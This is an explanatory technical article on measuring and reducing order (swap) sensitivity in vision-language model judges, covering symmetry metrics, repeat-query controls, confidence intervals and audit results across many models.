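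Phi-3.5-vision's low MMScore shows that it often failed even to separate related pictures from unrelated ones. A judge that never noticed any edit would give 10 to identical and transformed pairs and 1 to irrelevant ones. When the edit should be ignored, its MMScore would be 100%. When the edit should count, the mutual information between its scores and the correct ones would be 0.64, and the two sets of scores would have entropies of 0.64 and 1.10, so its MMScore would be 0.64 / ((0.64 + 1.10) / 2) = 73%. Phi-3.5-vision got less than half of that.

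An accurate judge is not necessarily symmetric, though. Suppose a judge gives identical pairs 10 and irrelevant pairs 1 in both orders, but gives transformed pairs 8 in one order and 5 in the other. Either score is still enough to identify the type of pair correctly, and the judge's MMScore is 90%. Its 1-RelaxSym is only 67%, because it fails on every transformed pair.

### What a gap proves

A symmetry test needs no correct answers, yet its results do say something about error. Suppose that a pair has one correct score, t, which is the same in both orders, and that the model gives s₁ in one order and s₂ in the other. The difference between the two scores can be split at t:

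s₁ − s₂ = (s₁ − t) + (t − s₂).

The size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its parts added together, so

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ |s₁ − t| + |s₂ − t|.

The right-hand side is the model's total error over the two orders. If the gap is 5, the two errors must add up to at least 5 points, so at least one answer is wrong by 2.5 points or more. The tester can conclude this without knowing t.

When the correct score t lies between the two scores, their total error equals the gap between them. Phi-3.5-vision's scores of 1 and 10 have a total error of 9 points whatever the correct score was, because every possible score lies between them. When t lies outside the two scores, the total error is larger than the gap. GPT-4o's sandwich scores of 8 and 3 were 5 points apart, but the correct score was 10, so their total error was 9 points.

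Agreement between the two orders does not limit how wrong both answers can be. If GPT-4o had given the sandwich 3 both times, the gap would have been 0, but the total error would have been 14.

Averaging the inequality over a whole test shows that a model's mean error per answer is at least half its mean gap. The nine valid pairs in the worked example have a mean gap of 11/9 = 1.22, so the model was off by at least 0.61 points per answer on average. A tester can therefore calculate a minimum mean error for natural photographs that nobody has labelled.

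The proof assumes a single correct score. If a range of scores is defensible, the proof guarantees only that the two answers' distances outside that range add up to at least the gap between the answers minus the width of the range. For example, if any score from 6 to 9 is reasonable for a slightly blurred copy, Qwen2-VL-7B's gap of 3 does not prove that either of its answers is wrong.

### Other measures

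The **mean signed gap** keeps the direction that RelaxSym discards. It is the average of s(a,b) − s(b,a) over the valid pairs. For the worked example it is +5/9 = +0.56, which suggests that the model scores pairs higher when the original comes first, but without pair 9 the average is 0. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the signed gap should be reported with the mean unsigned gap. The sign is meaningful only when the two items have distinct roles, such as an original and its edited copy, or a photograph and a caption. With two ordinary photographs, it depends on an arbitrary choice of which one to call a.

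Preferences have no numerical gap, so researchers count agreements instead. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPrefer*, showed models a video of a person along with two written descriptions of the person's emotions, and asked which description was better. They then swapped the descriptions and asked again. Their measure, **swap consistency**, is

(1/N) Σ 1[o(normal) = o(swapped)],

where o is the description the model preferred, or a tie, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outcomes are the same and 0 if not. Because o names the description and not its position, a judge that always answers "the first" scores 0%, whereas a judge that always gives the same similarity score gets 100% on RelaxSym. The constant judge returns in another form, however, because one that always answers "tie" is perfectly consistent.

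Lian and colleagues found that swap consistency was only weakly related to accuracy across their models and prompting methods. They concluded that the two measures capture different abilities and that a good judge needs both. Interpreting a consistency score also requires knowing which model made the comparison. In some of their methods, the VLM only described the video, and a separate text model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose between the two descriptions. A low score then reflects the text model's sensitivity to order at least as much as the VLM's.

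The measure is also used for images. In *PiD*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three commercial VLMs compare images from the paper's own image-generation method with images from older methods. Ties were not allowed. The win rate excluded invalid answers, and a pair counted as consistent only if the answers in both rounds were valid and favoured the same method.

High consistency is partly a consequence of the win rate, though Lu and colleagues read it as a sign that the judge is confident and the difference in quality is large. If a judge prefers one method 90% of the time in each order, two independent verdicts will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Consistency of 85% is therefore only three points above the baseline in this case, whereas it would be 35 points above the baseline for evenly matched methods, which is 50%.

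With more than two items there are more than two orders, and the usual measure is a **flip rate**. Paruchuri and colleagues put each question to the model in six different orders, or repeat some orders if fewer than six exist. They translate each answer back to the content it refers to, and count the item as flipped if the six answers are not all the same. This suits a user who wants to know whether the answer can change at all. But adding orders can raise the rate and never lower it. If a model gives its usual yes or no answer 95% of the time, independently in each order, two orders produce a flip on 9.5% of items and six produce one on 26.5%. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the number of orders is the same. In Paruchuri and colleagues' trials, three orders revealed most of the flips that six did, with half as many queries.

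Two images have only two possible orders, so Paruchuri and colleagues repeat them to make up the six calls. An answer may then flip because the model responds differently to the same prompt, so they also measure how often answers change when the order stays fixed.

| Measure | When it fits | What a judge that ignores the items gets |
|---|---|---|
| ε-RelaxSym | Similarity scores, where small gaps are harmless | 100% if it always answers 8 |
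| Mean signed gap | Similarity scores, where the two items have distinct roles | 0 if it always answers 8 |
| Swap consistency | Preferences between two items | 0% if it always answers "the first", 100% if it always answers "tie" |
| Flip rate | Questions about three or more items | 0% if its answer always names the same content |

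## Separating the effect of order from random variation

A symmetry score mixes the effect of order with the model's ordinary variation from one call to the next. To separate them, a tester has to measure how often the model's answer changes when the same input is repeated.

### Why one prompt can get two answers

The most familiar cause of random variation is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. If a judge gives "7" a 60% probability and "8" a 40% probability, two identical calls will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.

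*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured random variation in two small OpenAI models that compared written answers at a temperature of 1. Each model changed its verdict on about 14% of repeats on average. The median rate per question was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but the highest rate for any question was 56%, so most of the variation came from a minority of questions.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Identical calls can still differ because computers round their sums, so the result can depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server usually processes several users' requests as a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which it adds numbers. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning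 Buy?* (2026) explains, this shifts the last digits of the token scores and can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batched answers matched the solo answer, and the fourth diverged at token 58. If the judge writes its reason before its score, one different word in the reason can change the score.

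People who run a model on their own hardware can remove most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that slows the model by about 34% on average.

Users of commercial services usually have no such option. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four commercial judges of written answers ten times each at temperature 0. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the test set. The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not prevent the service from returning stored answers to repeated prompts.

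### The repeat-query control

The control uses the same pairs, wording and settings as the swap test:

1. Ask about each pair twice with item a first and twice with item b first. Make the four calls separately and mix the two orders over time, so that a change in the service affects both.
2. Translate preferences from positions to items. Two answers disagree if they name different items or, for similarity scores, if they differ by more than ε.
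3. Compare each answer from one order with each answer from the other. The share of these comparisons that disagree, averaged over all pairs, is the swap disagreement, D_swap.
4. Compare the two answers within each order. The share that disagree, averaged over both orders and all pairs, is the repeat disagreement, D_same.
5. Subtract: excess = D_swap − D_same.

Both rates must treat invalid answers the same way. If an invalid answer counts as a disagreement, D_swap is 100% minus the relaxed symmetry score, averaged over the repeated calls. A model with a repeat disagreement of 9% gives the same answer only 91% of the time when a call is repeated, so 91% is a fairer benchmark for its symmetry score than 100%.

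The repeat rate has to be measured with the same setup as the swap test. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that a text judge disagreed with itself on repeated runs for between 2.0% and 21.2% of prompts, depending on its setup. A rate measured on easy pairs or with another prompt could therefore be badly wrong.

The two rates must also use the same number of calls per comparison. In Ayyagari's main test, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different answers on 4.9% of items on average, but the answer changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of items. Subtracting the second figure from a two-call swap rate would hide a real effect of order. Comparing answers two at a time, as in the steps above, avoids this problem because extra calls make the average more precise without raising it. A tester who instead counts any change across six calls must use six calls for both rates.

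### What the difference means

Suppose a judge must choose between two items. Let p be the probability that it picks a when a comes first, and q the probability that it picks a when a comes second. If the calls are independent, the expected rates for that pair are

D_swap = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

D_same = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q),

and the difference simplifies to

D_swap − D_same = (p − q)².

The excess is zero when order has no effect on the probabilities and 100% when order determines the answer. Between those extremes it understates the effect, so it is not the share of pairs that order affects. For example, if a judge picks item a 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, order shifts its preference by 20 points, but the excess is only 4 points.

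A measured excess can fall below zero by chance, or systematically if the tester repeats only one order to save a call. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, D_swap is 42%, but repeating only the first order gives 48% disagreement. The excess is then −6 points, even though order clearly affects this judge's answers.

A tolerance can have the same effect. Suppose a judge splits evenly between 5 and 7 in one order and always answers 6 in the other. At ε = 1, scores from different orders never disagree, while repeats disagree half the time in the first order and never in the second. D_swap is therefore 0%, D_same is 25% and the excess is −25 points. For this reason, the excess is worth calculating at ε = 0 as well, where its expected value cannot be negative.

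The subtraction also cannot explain a single flip. A judge that picks either answer at random with equal probability will, on one pair in eight, give the same answer twice in one order and the opposite answer twice in the other, which looks exactly like an effect of order. The average excess is still zero because on other pairs the judge's two answers differ within both orders. Paruchuri and colleagues apply the same subtraction in FACET-PROBE and also treat the result as an estimate of excess instability rather than a breakdown of individual flips.

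High agreement across repeated runs in the same order is not evidence of symmetry, because a judge that always picks the first item will also give the same answer on every run. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the text judge with the highest repeat agreement, Qwen 3 8B at 99.2%, was also among the most biased towards one position.

### An audit of image-editing judges

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, October 2026) applied this kind of control to VLMs that judge edited images. Such a judge sees a photograph, an instruction such as "remove the car" and an AI image editor's result. The audit used 1,196 edits from five public benchmarks, which overlap and so amount to three independent pools of material.

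The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, an older scoring method run on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues requested temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. The judges rated each edit from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for quality and for preserving other details. In a separate part of the audit, they compared 616 pairs of edits, each pair made for the same request, and answered A, B or Tie.

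The researchers then introduced 13 cues that should not affect the verdict:

| Where the cue enters | Cues |
|---|---|
| Display | Swapping the two edits |
| Prompt | A false claim that other people liked the edit; the name of the model that made it |
| Picture as a whole | Stronger colours, a warm filter, extra brightness, a black border, a watermark, a band of text |
| Around the edited area | A caption, a red box, a magnified inset, a small unrelated sticker |

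A changed verdict shows bias only if the cue doesn't change the quality of the edit. Huang and colleagues checked this for the ten cues that alter the picture, using three other VLM setups and human annotators. Only the inset raised serious doubts, and the researchers left it out of the totals. Swapping the order of the two pictures needs no such check, because it changes neither picture.

The ratings had two baselines. One came from asking the judge again about 200 unaltered edits, and the other from re-saving the edited image as a high-quality JPEG, which makes no visible difference. The second baseline is needed because a nearly undecided judge may answer identical prompts identically but change its answer after any trivial change to the input, which repeating the query would not reveal. A tester could do the same for pairs by re-saving both images and keeping their order.

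Naming the editing model moved Gemini's ratings for following the instruction by an average of 1.78 points, up or down, barely more than the noise floor of 1.75 points from re-saving the image. Without that baseline, the shift would look like a strong bias. The false claim of approval had a clearer effect, raising all three ratings from all five judges by between 0.2 and 0.7 points. So did the sticker, which covered at most 4% of the picture and lowered the ratings by between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

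The swap test gave these results:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | Agreement with people in the original order, when the judge chose a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 87.8% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 31.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 64.8% | 49.9% |

Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-Plus reversed its judgement on 60.9% of pairs when they swapped the items, against 10.5% when they repeated the same order. The 64.8% in the table is probably higher because it also counts changes to or from a tie. The difference between the two reversal rates is 50.4 percentage points, so random variation explains only a small part of the reversals. The model agreed with people no more often than chance, which is consistent with a judge that often chooses by position.

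The other judges reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts on repetition, and all five reversed more often under the swap. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, which the researchers had planned as a separate replication, reversed 45.5% of 578 verdicts under the swap and 1.2% of 590 on repetition.

Qwen3.5-Plus was nevertheless the second most consistent of the five main judges when it rated edits one at a time, while Gemini was the least consistent at rating but the most stable under the swap. A repeat rate or bias measured on ratings therefore cannot substitute for one measured on comparisons. The percentages may also be hard to reproduce, because the researchers accessed the models through an intermediary service that did not reveal the models' exact versions.

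### A worked example with a confidence interval

Suppose a tester takes 100 photographs and makes five edited copies of each, giving 500 pairs. The tester asks a VLM whether the two pictures in each pair show the same object, twice in each order, for a total of 2,000 calls. All the answers are a valid yes or no, and they fall into three patterns:

| The four answers | Pairs | Swap disagreement | Repeat disagreement |
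|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 335 | 0% | 0% |
| One differs from the other three | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Same within each order, opposite between orders | 75 | 100% | 0% |
| **All pairs** | **500** | **24%** | **9%** |

The swap disagreement is (90 × 0.5 + 75) / 500 = 24%, the repeat disagreement is (90 × 0.5) / 500 = 9%, and the excess is 15 percentage points.

The precision of that figure depends on how the 75 pairs in the third row are spread over the photographs. Suppose 60 photographs have none of them, 25 have one each, 10 have three each and 5 have four each. Since pairs from one photograph are not independent, the interval has to allow for this clustering. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) deals with the same problem in another kind of test by resampling the original examples instead of the variants made from them. Here the procedure, known as a cluster bootstrap,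 is as follows:

1. Draw 100 photographs at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all five pairs from each drawn photograph, with all their answers. A photograph drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate both rates from this sample and subtract. Using one draw for both rates keeps the comparison paired, as *MisleadQA* (2026) does across its test conditions.
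4. Repeat the process several thousand times and sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The interval runs from roughly 11 to 20 points. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would give about 12 to 18, which is too narrow. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for this loss of information, the design effect:

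1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per photograph and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same photograph. In this example ρ is about 0.29, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.2. The 500 pairs are worth about 230 independent ones.

Resampling does not make a very small test reliable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few sources, and some benchmarks have only two to ten. The bootstrap also fails when the sample contains no disagreements. A model with none on 40 independent pairs gets an interval from 0% to 0%, although a true disagreement rate of 7% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

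### What to report

Readers need both rates as well as the difference. A judge with a swap disagreement of 24% and a repeat disagreement of 9% has the same 15-point excess as one with 16% and 1%, but it is much less reliable on a single call.

The rule for ties can change the result, as the two figures for Qwen3.5-Plus show. Swap consistency counts any change to or from a tie as a disagreement, as does a similar measure in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judges that compare advertisements in chatbot answers. That is a sensible default, but counting changes to or from a tie separately from changes between A and B is helpful because they are milder.

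The report should also give the share of invalid answers, which can be large. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were unreadable, largely because they reached the length limit before the verdict. Forcing a fixed answer format almost eliminated the problem. Ayyagari had also given the model the smallest possible reasoning allowance, which probably contributed. The report should therefore state the length limit and reasoning allowance, along with the temperature, any random seed and whether the service could return stored answers.

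The model's version and the dates of the calls are needed too, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing its name. For the invented test, a sufficient report could be this short:

> We asked Model X, version 2.1, whether two pictures showed the same object, using 500 pairs made from 100 photographs. We called the model twice for each pair in each order between 3 and 5 November 2026, at temperature 0, with no reasoning budget, a 200-token limit and caching switched off. The prompt allowed only yes or no, and all 2,000 answers were valid. Answers to the same pair disagreed in 24% of comparisons between orders and 9% of comparisons within the same order, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 20, from resampling photographs).

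## How symmetric models have proved to be

PairBench's results date from February 2025 and cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are out of date. Feizi and colleagues tested 23 VLMs and summarised ten of the strongest. The table gives each model's 1-RelaxSym, averaged over the four datasets. The last column excludes the image-text dataset for the four models that automatically scored 100% on it because their prompt format always put the image first.

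| Model | All four datasets | Without the automatic 100% |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 95.21% | 93.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 93.19% | – |
| GPT-4o | 91.53% | – |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 90.13% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.07% | – |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88.72% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.45% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.07% | 66.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 74.85% | – |
| InternVL2-8B | 74.63% | 66.2% |

InternVL2.5-8B failed on about one pair in 20 and InternVL2-8B on one in four. These averages make the models look better than they are, because many of the pairs are identical or unrelated pictures. If edited copies made up a third of the pairs and accounted for all of GPT-4o's failures, its failure rate on them was 3 × 8.47% ≈ 25%. Some of the failures may be random variation, however, because the test uses only one call per order.

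Larger models tended to be more symmetric. Feizi and colleagues saw this within the InternVL2.5 family, which runs from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training ("8B" in a name means 8 billion). But size is clearly not the only factor, since InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B are about the same size and their symmetry scores differ by 20.6 points. Google's lighter Gemini-1.5-Flash also scored 4.5 points higher on symmetry than Gemini-1.5-Pro.

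Raising the tolerance ε raised the scores, as the formula guarantees. Feizi and colleagues singled out the GPT-4o models as struggling with symmetry, even though GPT-4o's average is the third highest of the ten. This is probably because both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored low on the image-text pairs.

That weakness also makes the ranking unfair. InternVL2.5-8B was not meaningfully tested on the image-text pairs, whereas GPT-4o's average includes them. If GPT-4o scored below about 85% on those pairs, its average on the other three datasets was above 93.6%, and it was more symmetric than InternVL2.5-8B at comparing images.

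### Eighteen models and five kinds of reordering

For FACET-PROBE, Paruchuri and colleagues tested much newer models, between 4 and 25 May 2026. Six were commercial and 12 were open. The audit ran more than 400,000 trials on 12 datasets, at temperature 0 where the service allowed it, and covered five kinds of reordering, with six calls per item:

| What changes place | Average flip rate, 18 models |
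|---|---|
| Answer options in a multiple-choice question | 36% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% |
| Documents ranked by a search system | 26% |
| Images in a set | 24% |
| Text and images mixed together | 50% |

The 50% in the last row is probably somewhat too high. Most of those answers were free text, so another model judged whether an item's six answers meant the same thing. In a check on questions with short known answers, this method gave flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than comparing the answers directly with the correct ones.

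The images row is the closest to a swap of two pictures. The model saw between two and six images and a multiple-choice question about them, and only the images changed places. No model was free of flips:

| Model | Image order | Average of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 19% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 18% | 39% |
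| MedGemma 27B | 19% | 37% |
| MedGemma 4B | 19% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 20% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 26% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 23% | 42% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 58% | 59% |

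Small differences in the image column mean little, because it is based on the 195 medical questions and 18 general ones left after questions that refer to position were removed. With 195 independent questions, a flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The paper describes each column as an equal average of its datasets. If that holds here, the 18 general questions count as much as the 195 medical ones, and one flip among the 18 moves a model's rate by almost 3 points.

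A low flip rate is not always a good sign, because the answer options stayed in place when the images were swapped. A model that always chose option A would never flip.

### How much of the flipping comes from order

As a control, Paruchuri and colleagues sent two Gemini models each item six times in its original order, at temperature 0. On the medical image questions, the flip rates were:

| Model | Same order six times | Six orders | Difference |
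|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

Flash's 14% therefore looks worse than it is, because repetition alone produced most of it. The remaining 4 points are about eight questions, which could be chance. Pro's difference is about 14 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Order had a clearer effect in some of the text tests. When the answer options were reordered in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, order accounted for 51% to 75% of the flips. When passages of medical evidence were reordered, Pro's flip rate rose from 11% under repetition to 20%, and Flash's from 15% to 21%. These results hold only at temperature 0. At 0.7 and above, repetition alone produced almost as many flips as reordering on the medical questions, with or without images.

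The other 16 models had no such control at temperature 0, so their rates combine the effect of order with random variation. Paruchuri and colleagues called the six commercial models among them three times in each order and took the majority answer, which should remove many random flips. The flip rates changed by no more than 4 points, which suggests that random variation was not the main cause but doesn't measure its effect on each model.

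### Capability and flipping

More capable models flipped less. To measure capability, Paruchuri and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to compare candidates and questions:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α(θ − β − δ − γ).

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For each of the six orders, δ is a shift shared by all the questions in a dataset, and γ is a further shift for an individual question.

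The Spearman correlation between the ability score θ and the average flip rate over all five kinds of reordering was about −0.95, which is very strong, but there are three reasons for caution. The 18 models come from a handful of families and are not independent. The ability scores come from the same trials as the flip rates. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because when a question has one correct answer, a model that gets it right in all six orders cannot flip, so high accuracy limits the flip rate. A weak model could also avoid flipping by giving the same wrong answer every time, but in practice the weak models did not. The best open model from each of four families flipped on 36% of items on average, against 17% for the best model from each of the three commercial developers.

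The pattern is weaker for image order alone. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between image flip rate and average flip rate on the other four kinds is only about 0.6. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher ability score than all 12 open models, but also a higher image flip rate than eight of them. Within the Qwen3.5-VL family, the 2B model did worse than the 0.8B, and the 27B did worse than the 9B. MedGemma's low rates may reflect its medical training, because nearly all the usable image questions were medical.

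A second fit of the formula used agreement with the model's most common answer instead of correctness, so γ captures instability rather than error. The spread of γ was 1.73 times as large for images as for answer options, which seems to contradict the lower flip rate for images. But the uncertainty intervals for the two spreads overlap, so the ratio is weak evidence that images are the less stable input. Also, δ cannot show a preference for, say, the first image, because the third order of one question may put the images in different places from the third order of another.

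### What the models' stated confidence leaves out

A user might hope that a model would at least report low confidence when its answer depends on order. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this with seven models on medical text questions. The model received three pieces of evidence one at a time, gave its confidence from 0 to 1 after each, and then answered. The researchers subtracted the doubt it expressed after the third piece from its flip rate:

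mismatch = flip rate − (1 − confidence).

A model that was 90% confident but flipped on 40% of questions would have a mismatch of 30 points. All seven models had a positive mismatch, from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for GPT-5.4-mini. More capable models tended to have smaller mismatches.

This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because confidence refers to one answer, whereas a flip can occur anywhere among six. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, with independent errors in each order, would give six correct answers on only 0.9⁶ = 53% of questions. It would therefore flip on up to 47% and have a mismatch of up to 37 points, even though its confidence is accurate. GPT-5.4-mini's 62.1 is too large to explain this way at that level of confidence, but Opus's 8.8 might not indicate overconfidence at all. The test also involved no images, so it is only indirect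 evidence about visual comparisons.

### When an image and a text change places

PairBench's image-text results suggested that models may be less consistent when the two items are different kinds of input, and two later studies support this. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models a typed passage and a picture of a second passage, then reversed their order. Each passage supported a different wrong answer to a question the model had already answered correctly from memory. For example, if the model had correctly said that a politician was born in Geneva, the typed passage might give the birthplace as Lyon and the pictured one as Turin.

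The researchers asked each question three times and credited a source only if the model gave that source's answer every time. With I and T as the shares of questions on which the model followed the image and the text, they measured its preference as

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T),

which runs from −100 (always the text) to 100 (always the image). On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets, InternVL3-8B had a G of −93 when the image came first and 59 when the text came first. In other words, it mostly believed whichever source came second. Eight of the 13 models changed their overall preference in this way on ConflictQA, and six did on the other dataset, NQ-Swap.

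Lee and colleagues also counted how often the preferred source changed on individual questions:

| Model | ConflictQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.6% | 27.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.6% | 29.0% |
| OmniVinci | 66.8% | 34.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

LLaVA's near-perfect record is another case of a constant judge, because it followed the text almost regardless of order. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is more informative because it is one of the few in which an older and a newer model from the same developer were given the same test. GPT-5.4 was steadier than GPT-4o on one dataset but less steady on the other.

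The images in that study were pictures of text, so the results may not carry over to photographs. *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) tested seven older open models on ordinary image questions, changing only the image's place in the prompt. It took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave the options, with no random sampling. Compared with putting the image at the start, putting it just before the question changed 4.2% of answers, putting it between the question and the options changed 18.5%, and putting it at the end changed 41.0%. Accuracy fell from 70.8% with the image at the start to 52.2% with it at the end.

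Zhang did not swap two items for comparison, but swapping a photograph and its caption also moves the image relative to the text. A model sensitive to that change could therefore give asymmetric scores even if it had no trouble comparing the two.

### When the images are the choices

In FACET-PROBE's image test, the pictures served as evidence for an answer. Judges often have to choose between the pictures themselves, and these choices seem to be less stable. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed judges two to four pictures made by competing computer-vision methods and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. They tested the effect of order on six judges with 309 questions, rotating the pictures so that each appeared in every position.

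Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same picture in every rotation on 64.7% of questions. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, did so on only 20.4%, not far above the 13.8% expected from random choice. Yet each judge's accuracy, averaged over the rotations, was within 4 points of its accuracy in the standard order. About as many answers became right after a rotation as became wrong, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the instability.

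Swapping just two pictures can also change many verdicts. In Huang and colleagues' audit of image-editing judges, Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its judgements. *Are VLM Identity Judgments Logically Consistent?* tested whether models could tell if two photographs show the same person. All but two of the models always answered "different", and those two contradicted themselves on 14% to 26% of pairs when the photographs were swapped. On up to 38.5% of the cases tested, they also matched photograph A with B and B with C but not A with C.

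### Why the figures do not share a scale

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% of questions in FACET-PROBE's image test and on 35% in VisionQ. Both figures depend on the task and on what counts as a change, so neither is the model's true rate of asymmetry.

The counting rule alone can make an enormous difference. Suppose that a judge gives an edited picture 8 in 80% of calls and 7 in the other 20%, whatever the order:

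| What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Scores more than 1 point apart in two orders, as in PairBench | 0% |
| Any difference between two orders | 32% |
| Any difference across six orders, as in FACET-PROBE | 74% |

The judge is the same in all three rows, and order does not affect it. The second figure is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, and the third is 1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶.

The tasks differ too. Many of PairBench's pairs are easy, while VisionQ's pictures often differ only slightly, and even the best of its 21 judges agreed with the expected answer on only 69% of questions. A score can also shift by a single point, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same. Failure rates can therefore be compared directly only between models that took the same test. GPT-4o's 8.5% on PairBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 10% on FACET-PROBE's image test are not evidence that nothing has improved.

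A brief search in December 2026 found no swap results for models released after May 2026. The link with capability suggests that newer models flip less often, but GPT-5.4-mini's image results show that a particular model may not follow this trend.

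## Why order changes the verdict and what reduces the effect

Most VLMs use the first picture when they process the second, but not the reverse. This imbalance is built into how they handle text. Researchers with access to a model's internals have reduced it directly. Users who see only the answers have to work around it, and each workaround has drawbacks and sometimes fails.

### How one picture affects the other

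A typical VLM handles a pair of pictures in four steps:

1. The image encoder turns each picture into tokens, which here are lists of numbers describing parts of the picture. LLaVA, an open model, uses 576 tokens per picture.
2. The software lines up all the tokens of the prompt in one row, with one picture ahead of the other.
3. In each layer of the model, every token takes in information from other tokens. This process is called attention, and a rule called the causal mask limits it to tokens earlier in the row.
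4. The model writes its answer from the end of the row, where it can draw on everything before.

The causal mask suits text because a model learning to predict the next word must not see that word in advance. Two pictures being compared have no natural order, but most VLMs still apply the mask to them.

In a toy model of the effect, each picture is a single token, with contents a and b, and a token that can attend to the other replaces 20% of its own contents with the other's. Suppose only the second token can attend to the first. When a comes first, its token stays a and the second becomes 0.8b + 0.2a. If the answer weighs the two tokens equally, it is based on 60% a and 40% b. Swapping the pictures changes this to 60% b and 40% a, so the verdict may change even though the pictures are the same. If both tokens could attend to each other, or neither could, the mixture would be 50/50 in both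 orders.

Real models do not weigh the tokens equally, so the first picture does not always dominate. Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, also affect how strongly one token attends to another. The picture nearer the end of the prompt could therefore count for more, even with the causal mask removed.

A model can also learn from its training data to treat the two positions differently. *MVDG* (2026) describes an image-pair classifier that became less accurate when its inputs were swapped, probably because some images had appeared more often as the reference picture during training. The remedy was to swap a random half of the training pairs and to use comparison features that are the same in both orders, such as the absolute difference between the numbers representing each picture. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that consistent ordering in training data may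 also affect VLMs, but they did not test this.

### Changing the attention between images

The most direct evidence about the causal mask comes from an experiment that altered it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) first shuffled the images in four existing benchmarks several times and compared each model's answers in its most and least accurate runs. Close to 30% of the answers differed for most of the open models, and about 25% differed for GPT-4o. The open model Idefics2 mistook a dog for a cat after the images moved, so order can affect what a model perceives as well as how it weighs what it perceives.

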